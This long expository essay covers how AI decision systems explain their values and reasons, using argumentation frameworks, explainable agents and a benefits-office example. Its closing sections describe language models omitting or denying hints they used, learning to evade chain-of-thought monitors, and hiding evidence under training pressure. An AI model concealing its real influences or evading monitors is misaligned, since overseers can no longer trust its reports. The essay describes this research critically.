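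Here is how the rule works for a claimant who lives 30 miles from the hospital. She qualifies only if her husband is staying there, because out-patients' spouses must live at least 50 miles away. She says that he is staying there, and this is the only condition the office has not checked. The officer and the program produce two arguments:

- **Pay:** pay today, so that she can visit tomorrow. (Prompt help)
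- **Verify:** wait for the hospital's record, so that the office pays only those who qualify. (Accuracy)

The arguments Pay and Verify attack each other. If the office ranks prompt help above accuracy, the attack on Pay fails and the attack on Verify succeeds, so the office should pay. If it ranks accuracy higher, the reverse holds and it should verify. Without a ranking, both attacks succeed and the method does not determine which action to take.

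Now a colleague adds a third argument:

- **Debt:** do not pay yet, because if she fails the condition, the office will take the money back and she may be unable to afford her next visit. (Prompt help)

Debt attacks Pay in the name of the same value, so ranking prompt help first no longer protects Pay. Debt defeats it, and Verify stands under either ranking. Then the officer telephones the ward:

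- **Call:** the ward confirms that her husband is staying there. (Fact)

This defeats both Verify and Debt, since she can no longer fail the condition. Pay has no undefeated attacker left.

| Arguments put forward | Prompt help ranked first | Accuracy ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, Verify | Pay | Verify |
| Pay, Verify, Debt | Verify | Verify |
| Pay, Verify, Debt, Call | Pay | Pay |

The officer needs to cite a ranking of values only in the first row. In the other two rows, people who disagree about values should still agree about what to do. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it holds under every ranking, and subjectively acceptable if it holds under some. "Objectively" is a strong word for this, because the table shows that adding one argument can change the result.

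In Bench-Capon's example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Hal defends this by appealing to the value of life, and Carla claims compensation by appealing to the value of property. Taking the insulin also endangers Carla's life, so there is an objection to Hal's defence that also rests on the value of life. Bench-Capon works through all six arguments and finds that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, whichever value ranks higher. If Carla is instead a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, the objection about her life disappears and the answer depends on the ranking.

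When defending a decision, it helps to look first for facts and for objections based on the other side's own value, because either can settle a dispute that comparing values would leave open.

### An agent that explains its coffee

Several researchers have built programs that produce explanations of this kind. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their own behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and what he called valuings, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. They added valuings to a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that stores explicit beliefs and goals and selects plans to achieve those goals.

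An example agent from 2021 has three ways to get coffee. The kitchen machine makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a pod machine that makes good coffee, also free, but she has to be in her office. A shop sells very good coffee. The program stores these options as a tree, with each option's conditions and labels for its quality, cost and distance. A ranking of these three values puts quality first.

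Suppose the agent goes to the shop and someone asks why. The program builds the answer from the tree and a record of what the agent did:

1. It finds the condition that made the chosen option possible: the agent had money.
2. It finds conditions that ruled out other options: Ann was not in her office.
3. For each option that was possible but not chosen, it adds a preference: the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's.
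4. It adds the goal that the action served, any later step that the action prepared for, and any option that the agent had already tried without success.

The researchers then asked 109 people recruited online to rank five explanations of the agent's behaviour. People preferred two of them. One gave a specific valuing, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The other combined a general valuing, that this was the best possible coffee available, with a relevant belief, such as that the agent had no money. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and beliefs, ranked lower. The general valuing on its own usually came last, except in the group where the agent had gone to the shop and the statement was literally true.

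*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a second survey, in which a phone assistant unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11, while including beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and including desires by 1.7. Mentioning how one step prepared for another cut the odds by 69 per cent, but only the longest explanation mentioned this, so people may have disliked its length instead.

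These studies support including values in explanations, but they asked people to rank explanations by preference, and people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them judge the action. The "values" in the studies were quality, price and travel time, which few people feel strongly about. A claimant may react differently if she learns that the office ranked accuracy above her visit.

In the bus example, the explanation has a clear benefit because it includes the assistant's belief that getting home quickly matters most to the user. If the user would rather save money or get some exercise, they now know what to correct.

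### Shorter answers and trust

People often ask why someone did one thing instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, extended the coffee program to answer such contrastive questions. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own staff card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the shop's. If they ask why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the answer keeps only two of those parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew beyond ten parts.

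Winikoff also tested the answers on 104 people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive ones and one read none. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. Without any explanation it was 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from either. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

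Readers did not always prefer the shorter answer. In one scenario, the robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn, which was probably what people wanted to know. Winikoff concludes that the person asking should say which alternative they have in mind.

How much trust an explanation produces is a poor measure of its quality. If an office ranks its own convenience above prompt help, a good explanation should make claimants trust the office less. Winikoff's systems were behaving well, so the drop in confidence was a real drawback, but a better study would include systems with bad priorities and check whether people notice.

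People surveyed about household robots in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) were more likely to want an explanation the more the robot's behaviour had surprised them. An office could therefore give a short reason with every decision and a longer explanation to people who ask.

### A robot that compares duties

The coffee agent's developers wrote its ranking. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) examines a robot that learned its priorities from ethicists' judgements. The robot helps an elderly person and has six possible actions and seven duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. It scores each action on each duty, from 2 (satisfies it a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot).

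In one situation, the robot has a full battery and has reminded the patient to take a medicine, but the patient has refused. The table shows the scores for the four actions that satisfy at least one duty. It omits three duties, on which all four actions score 0.

| Action | Stay ready for work | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will call an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
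| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to its waiting position | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To choose between two actions, the robot subtracts one row of scores from the other and compares the differences with a learned principle. The principle consists of ten sets of minimum differences, and an action is preferable if its differences meet every minimum in at least one set. A learning program derived these sets from pairs of actions where ethicists had agreed which was preferable.

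Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning violates the duty less, so warning is preferable. Compared with waiting, warning is two points better on avoiding harm, but two points worse on doing good and one point worse on autonomy. One of the ten sets covers this case. It requires the action to be at least one point better on avoiding harm, and allows it to be up to two points worse on doing good and any amount worse on autonomy. If warning had been three points worse on doing good, it would not have met this set.

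The earlier version of the robot could make this choice but not explain it, because the reasons lay in the scores and the learned minimums. Liao and colleagues turned both into arguments for and against each action and applied Dung's method. The argument for warning stands, and arguments based on warning defeat those for the other three actions. The robot could then explain that a warning protects the patient as well as a call to the overseer would, but interferes less with the patient's wishes.

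This explanation is more informative than one based on a fixed ranking, because it shows how much of one value the robot gave up for another. But it depends on scores that also need justification. In the table, returning to the waiting position is scored as doing the patient good, and giving a warning is scored as failing to. If the patient's daughter asked why, the explanation would have to include the examples from which the robot learned its scores.

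### A robot with rules about shopping

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explains an agent's actions in terms of its norms. In one example, a robot is in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave with everything and a stronger rule never to leave with anything it has not bought. The researchers wrote these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

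When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program constructs a sequence of actions in which the robot does so and checks which rules this would break. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done this (by picking up both items and paying for only the watch) and which rule it would have broken (the one against taking things it has not bought).

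The user can also ask what the robot would do under different rules. If the user asks it to suppose that it need not bring everything, the robot answers that it would have left the shop without breaking any rule. The user can then make the change permanent with another command. This is useful in a hybrid system because a person can see how a new rule would change the robot's behaviour before adopting it.

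Finally, the user can ask why stealing the glasses would have been worse than coming home without the watch. The robot replies only that it is worse. It has a ranking of rules but no account of what they protect, so it cannot mention property or the shopkeeper's interests. Likewise, a benefits program that explained its decisions only by norms could tell a claimant that the rule on checking outranks the rule on prompt payment, but not why.

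Kasenberg and colleagues note other limits. New rules automatically take priority over old ones, and users must state exactly which rule they want to remove. A malicious user could also remove the rule against stealing, so they suggest letting only trusted users remove rules and making some rules permanent. More recently, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues describe norms as flexible constraints that an agent can violate. The more often an agent may violate norms, the more it needs values to explain why.

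### Values in plain language

Developers of these systems had to write every goal, duty or rule in a form that a program could search. With a language model, they can state values in ordinary words. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave values and preferences to agents that use websites on a person's behalf, and found that these changed both the agents' actions and their reasoning. Some agents linked a value to something on the page, such as one that looked for a family-owned business because the user valued tradition. Others mentioned values without connecting them to their actions. One cited "universalism", a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, and then clicked on a discount.

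Observers can test whether a value shows in behaviour by trying to infer it. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), researchers gave an embodied agent a ranking of seven values and asked people to infer the ranking from its actions. The researchers concluded that the agent's behaviour meaningfully reflected the assigned values. The test is demanding because finding an explanation pleasant to read does not help people pass it. In a related comparison with only 13 participants, people's judgements of how well the agent had served its values correlated strongly with a language model's judgements.

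Plain instructions give less control than a written ranking. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate a question and users set a weight for each value. Setting a weight to zero removes that value from the formal judging, but values from the models' training still influence what they write. An office that sets the weight for "cost to the public purse" to zero therefore cannot be sure that cost no longer affects the system's advice. Establishing whether models act on the values they state also requires evidence beyond those statements.

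### Finding the values that matter

Someone has to decide which values go into such a system. Existing lists of basic human values, such as the one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, are very general. The slides for Jonker's *Self-Reflective Hybrid Intelligence* show the difficulty by comparing tweets about Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter. Both sides wrote about fairness in similar terms, but one associated subversion with encouragement and defiance, and the other with overthrow and mayhem.

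Jonker recommends values specific to a context, and describes a method for finding them called Axies, which Liscio and colleagues published in 2022. It starts from a large collection of opinions on a topic, such as answers to a survey, and has two phases:

1. In exploration, several people each read opinions and write their own list of values. A language-processing program always shows them the opinion that differs most from those they have already read, so that they meet a wide range of views early.
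2. In consolidation, the people compare their lists and merge them, again with help from the program. If one person lists freedom, safety, fairness and mental health, and another lists freedom, safety, prosperity and pleasure, the group might end up with all six.

The researchers tried Axies on 60,000 survey answers about COVID-19 measures and 3,000 about the move to green energy. The resulting values were more specific to their context than Schwartz's values. When members of the public labelled opinions with values, they used the Axies values more often and agreed more with one another. This agreement matters because a value helps explain an action only if the speaker and the listener recognise it in the same cases.

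A benefits office could apply Axies to complaints and appeals. It might find that claimants don't want to tell their story twice, a concern no general list of values would include. But a list drawn from complaints and appeals would miss the values of people who never complain, and Axies has no way to rank the values it finds.

Another approach is to infer a person's values from conversation. For *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with a chatbot for several weeks. The researchers then held two-hour interviews in which they showed participants the values an AI had extracted and its reasons for choosing them. This approach is closer to how colleagues learn what matters to each other, though a claimant may not want a benefits program to study them that way.

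### Reflecting on values together

Values and priorities also change while a system is in use. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2024) proposes that people and AI systems should review them together, arguing that neither can do this well alone. A person cannot reflect on thousands of fraud checks a second, and may stop paying attention if moral problems are rare. An AI system may be unable to interpret values in context.

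Their proposal, from Delft University of Technology, combines a feedback loop from software engineering with a method from moral philosophy. The method, wide reflective equilibrium, compares general principles, judgements about particular cases, and background theories about the world. When these conflict, people revise whichever seems least secure until they fit together. In the benefits office, the loop might work like this:

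1. **Monitor.** The program reports that claims from people without a bank account take nine days longer than others. An officer could equally raise the alarm.
2. **Analyse.** The program and the officers explain to each other what is happening. The program holds these claims because it cannot match names to accounts. The officers explain that many of these claimants are poor and need the money soonest.
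3. **Plan.** They compare the principle (check identity before paying) with their judgement that these delays are unfair, and decide to accept a pension letter as proof. The people have the final say, and the office records the reasons.
4. **Execute.** The office makes the change and monitors its effects, including any rise in wrong payments.

The Delft chapter illustrates the framework with an agent that helps a person negotiate fairly, and much of the framework is still a plan for research. The main difficulty is the first step, because the program can report a problem only if someone has already chosen a measure that reveals it, such as waiting time by type of claimant. Jonker and colleagues accept that it is hard to turn values into measures without ambiguity, which is one reason they want people to watch for problems too.

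### Vague words, fitted rankings and disagreement

Critics can object that value words are too vague to explain anything. "Accuracy" could mean paying nobody who is ineligible or refusing nobody who is eligible, and these aims often conflict. Defining what counts as promoting the value partly solves this problem. If the office defines prompt help as payment within two working days, anyone can check whether a decision served it. Asking, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do, whether the goal really promotes the stated value can prompt such a definition. But a definition can miss part of what people meant. For example, an office could pay within two days and still make claimants wait an hour on the telephone.

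A more serious worry is that people can choose a ranking of values afterwards to fit whatever they did. An officer can justify paying by ranking prompt help first, or waiting by ranking accuracy first. Bench-Capon's paper even includes advice on which argument to attack, and with which value, to change an unwelcome result. This is fair in an open debate, where opponents can do the same, but a refused claimant can rarely reply.

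Comparing decisions limits this freedom. Three values, such as prompt help, accuracy and privacy, can be ranked in six ways. If an officer says in one case that prompt help outweighed accuracy, three rankings remain. If accuracy outweighs privacy in the next case, only one remains, with prompt help first and privacy last. If the officer then delays a payment to protect privacy, that decision contradicts the ranking, and the officer must admit a mistake or point to a relevant difference between the cases. The check is stronger if the office publishes its ranking before the decisions. An inventive officer can always find some difference, so somebody has to judge whether it is relevant.

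Researchers disagree about whether reasons found after the event are acceptable. Langley accepts only explanations that give real insight into why an agent acted, which excludes systems whose decisions nobody can interpret. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) accept reasons found later. They argue that people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards, and that society can ignore the original motive if the action and the reasons comply with its moral and legal standards. They propose a separate program that searches for such reasons before an opaque system acts and blocks actions it cannot justify.

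Their proposal would prevent some indefensible decisions even if nobody understood the system that made them. It is less useful for predicting what the system will do next. A program might delay claims from one neighbourhood, and the second program might find a sound reason, based on accuracy, for each delay. Every explanation would pass, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared these claims with similar ones from elsewhere.

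People can disagree about values even when everyone is clear and consistent. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) applies Bench-Capon's method to a dispute between a bank and a customer, and notes that courts may rank the values differently and that rankings may change over time. It also notes that the ranking can show which side will be favoured before anyone has considered all the arguments. A customer might fairly complain that the court had decided in advance. But an explicit ranking at least gives the customer something to appeal against, which they would not have if a judge applied the same priorities without stating them.

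*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) looks for arguments that all agents accept instead of using a single ranking of values. Each agent judges the arguments by its own view of how far a fact promotes or violates a value, and by its own limit on what it will tolerate. Two officers with opposite rankings would agree on nothing if they had only the arguments for paying and for verifying, but both would accept paying after the call to the ward. If no fact brings them to agreement, the office still has to act, so someone with the authority to do so must choose the ranking. For a public benefit, that choice belongs to the legislature or the minister who answers to it, and the officer can then tell the claimant who set the priority.

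## Are the reasons and values that an agent states the ones that moved it?

The program at the benefits office recommends holding a claim for checks and says the reason is that the letter from the ward has no date. This reason is plausible and true, and it justifies the delay because the office's guidance allows staff to hold claims with undated letters. But the missing date may have played no part in the decision. The program might hold most claims from one postcode and then give any flaw it finds in the file as the reason.

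A stated reason or value is faithful if it actually influenced the belief or action. The officer cannot establish this by checking the file, because the letter really has no date. Instead, the officer has to change the supposed influence and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the office copies a batch of claims, varies only the date on the letter and the postcode, and runs every version through the program. These invented figures give the share of claims the program holds:

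| | Postcode X | Postcode Y |
|---|---|---|
| Letter undated | 80% | 30% |
| Letter dated | 78% | 28% |

Adding a date lowers the share by two points, while changing the postcode lowers it by 50, so the program's stated reason makes almost no difference.

The office needs to test all four combinations because one influence can hide another. If an undated letter and postcode X were each enough to make the program hold the claim, it would still hold the claim after the office changed only one of them. A tester who changed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

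Test sets built around a known rule show whether an agent applies that rule. Testing faithfulness also requires the agent's own account of its reasons, to compare with its behaviour. The agent may cite something that didn't influence its behaviour, or leave out something that did. Either error can be sincere, because an agent can believe a mistaken explanation of its own conduct.

### Causes that people do not report

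Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind on people and added several of their own. In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

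In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

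About a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect when the researchers asked directly. To judge whether this was real insight, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = people who reported an influence ÷ (target answers with the cue − target answers without it)

Suppose 20 of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the word pair, compared with 10 of 100 who have not learned it. The cue accounts for about ten answers. If eight students report an influence, the ratio of reports to those ten answers is 80 per cent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words far more people reported being influenced than the cue could have influenced.

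People also cited influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract. But 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

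Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own actions by judging what would plausibly move someone to act that way, rather than by recalling what moved them. On this view, their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. As support, Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who had only read descriptions of several experiments made much the same mistakes about the causes as the participants did.

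An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier fits this account. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Just under a third reported that the hint had helped. Before swinging the cord, Maier showed some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint instead, which seems a more plausible source of the idea of tying a weight to a cord.

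These results have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In the detergent experiment, about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it without the cue, so their mother's choice of detergent may have been the real reason. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

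### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave a false reason, which comparing groups cannot do. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph.

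Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Making the two faces less alike did not improve detection, but giving participants unlimited time to choose improved it somewhat.

Most participants explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. Some cited features that only this face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features cannot have influenced the original choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile while holding the photograph of a solemn woman. Many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

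Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices, so a listener could not have spotted the false reasons from how people gave them. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it with jam and tea as well. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

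The experiment by Johansson and colleagues does not establish the radical reading they mention, that people usually invent the reasons they give. The participants had false evidence about what they had chosen, which could mislead even people who normally report their reasons accurately.

A more recent objection is that many people notice the swap but do not say so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 people and colour photographs, swapping eight choices per person. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84 per cent of the swapped pictures and seldom picked one that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they had not objected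 to.

Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they had not made.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original 2005 experiment used. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at first. Their pupils still widened, but pupil size did not predict which swaps they would report. Grassi and colleagues' participants also reported swaps far more often than those in 2005, perhaps because people suspect a computer error more readily than a card trick. A Lund University thesis by Vogel found that people miss some swaps even after being told to look for them, and reluctance to report a swap cannot easily explain that.

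People may also remember their real opinion while defending another. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic various faces looked. The researchers then showed them some of their ratings, altered by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41 per cent of these changes. But when they later learned that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall their own, they gave the false rating only 3 per cent of the time.

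If Grassi and colleagues are right, choice blindness is weaker evidence of how well people know themselves, but it is still grounds for caution about stated reasons. Someone who notices the swap and politely explains it anyway is insincere, and someone who misses it is mistaken, but neither gives a reason that influenced the choice. Similarly, an officer who approved a claim might give reasons for refusing it if a supervisor asked "Why did you refuse this one?", whether or not the officer noticed the error.

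### What people can report

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people can be good at explaining a different kind of choice. In their main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used simplifying rules, such as judging by one attribute alone.

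The researchers estimated from each person's choices which weights and rules they had used. In two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. For films it averaged 0.57. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. People described their method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which rules they had and had not used, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

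This surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The scientists guessed 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80.

The findings partly support Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be accurate about noticeable and plausible influences. Every attribute in these studies was on the screen, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. But Nisbett and Wilson also expected outside observers to do just as well, and observers did worse when Morris and colleagues showed them all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. Their average correlation was lower than participants' by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films.

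The choosers' advantage may come from observing their own thinking, as Morris and colleagues suggest, or from knowing their long-standing tastes. Someone who has always hated traffic noise could correctly report how much it affected their choices without remembering any of them. Either way, the person who decided can give information that an outsider could not easily infer.

A supervisor can therefore learn something by asking officers how they weighed a claimant's savings against a missing contribution. Asking whether they refuse more claims at the end of a long shift would be riskier, because that influence is more like the position of the stockings. The supervisor also cannot simply trust the officers who seem most self-aware, because accuracy in these studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and neither reasoning ability nor people's ratings of their own insight reliably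 predicted it.

### The hint test

Many language models now write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become harder with future models.

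The working is useful for this only to the extent that it mentions what influences the answer. Researchers test that with hints:

1. They ask a model a question with several possible answers and record its choice.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer, since the hint probably influenced those.
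4. They check whether the model mentions the hint in its working or in its final answer.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), that work found that text suggesting an answer could strongly shift models' choices, even though their written reasoning did not mention it. Researchers later found that models trained to reason at length sometimes denied seeing a hint that they had plainly used.

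*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| In both its working and its answer | 32.3% |
| Only in its working | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A reader would learn of the hint from the final answer alone in about a third of these cases, and from the answer and working together in 88 per cent. The rates varied greatly between models and kinds of hint. For some combinations, the model left the hint out of its answer in more than 90 per cent of cases after acknowledging it in its working.

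In the most common result, the model's working shows the influence but the explanation written for the user omits it, much as some participants noticed the swapped picture and explained it anyway. An office can therefore fix part of the problem by asking for the working as well as the answer.

Hint tests have the same difficulty with chance as the detergent experiment. A model often answers the same question differently when asked again, so some of its switches have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer to 100 of 1,000 questions without a hint and to 200 with one, and mentions the hint in 80 of those 200 cases. That is 40 per cent of the cases, but if about 100 of the 200 answers would have been the same without the hint, the model may have acknowledged as many as 80 per cent of the real influences.

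*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes three kinds of test for how much a chain of thought reveals, including tests that intervene by changing an influence. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) releases some of these tests and adds a way to filter the questions so that random variation distorts the results less.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Maier's experiment helps show how. One participant reported realising that the cord would swing with a weight on it. The moving cord may have prompted this thought, but the thought may still have led the person to tie on the weight. Likewise, a hint may make a model look again at one answer and find a real argument for it. If the model then writes down the argument but not the hint,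 its working is incomplete, but the reason it gives may be faithful. To test this, researchers would have to change the argument as well as the hint.

When a person and a machine work together, a hint matters even if it only prompts the machine to produce an argument. Suppose the officer types "looks like a refusal to me" above the facts of a claim, and the program recommends refusal, citing missing contributions. The officer may take this for an independent second opinion. But if the program would have recommended payment without the note, its agreement adds little support for refusal, even if the argument faithfully reports how it reached the recommendation. The office can check whether notes change the recommendations by rerunning some claims without them.

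### Working that reveals less

A model can be influenced by something without writing it down, and newer models can do more without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) examines two warning signs. One is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, since a model that can solve a problem this way has less need to write out its reasons. The other is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains, which could help it leave things out.

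The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each chunk of text that comes next. A model that gives every correct chunk a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower that number. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity after the first stage of training went with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the model's control over its chain of thought, as could training on text written by other models.

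This problem is hard to fix because developers want lower perplexity, which makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to less monitorable chains of thought, and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that its Astra model's chain of thought revealed less about the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did about theirs.

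Neither warning sign measures faithfulness directly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both are imperfect. A model that could reason silently might still write an honest account of its reasoning, just as a person who can add in their head may show their working. But readers would have less reason to assume that the model had written down the important steps.

Training can also make the working less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes. Developers may penalise a model when a monitor finds something bad in its working, which can teach it to hide the evidence instead of changing its behaviour. They may also accidentally let the working affect the model's grades. Even if they grade only the answers, the same model writes the working, so habits it learns for answers can spread there. The paper adds badly specified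 rewards to this list, meaning rewards for something other than what the developers wanted.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a possible remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards a model for working that is informative about its output. The measure they use is mutual information, the amount by which reading the working reduces uncertainty about the output:

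mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the working

For example, if a program pays half of all claims and holds the other half, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the program's working lets the reader predict every decision, it provides one bit. If the reader can predict nine in ten, it provides about 0.53 bits, and if the reader can still only guess, it provides none.

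Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose working had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and it improved all three. The method doesn't reward the model for pleasing a monitor, so it avoids one way of teaching the model to hide things. But informative working is not necessarily faithful. A program could write "this claim needs checks" before every hold, which would predict its decisions perfectly without revealing that it was responding to the postcode. So the method is best combined with tests that change the suspected influence.

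### Professed values and actual choices

An office can't easily remove a value from a decision, but it can test the value's influence by changing how much each option would serve it. Suppose the program's stated values rank prompt help above accuracy. The office gives it claims in which waiting would delay the money by either one day or six, and the risk of a wrong payment is either 2 or 10 per cent. If the program pays nine in ten of the low-risk claims and two in ten of the high-risk ones, whether the delay is one day or six, accuracy influences its choices and prompt help doesn't.

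Researchers sometimes call a mismatch between professed values and conduct a value-action gap. Finding one requires a series of choices in which the values conflict. If a shopping agent cites "universalism" and then clicks on a discount, the click may still be consistent with that value, because the cheaper product might also have been the fairer one. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices per person to estimate nine weights. Their method would suit language models well, since a model can make thousands of such choices without fatigue.

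Where a professed value comes from also matters. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and is used in training them. The company accepts that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals and commits to being open about where it falls short. A model trained on such a document can presumably recite the values in it well, so reciting them is weak evidence that they guide the model's actions. People can likewise recite their employer's mission statement without acting on it.

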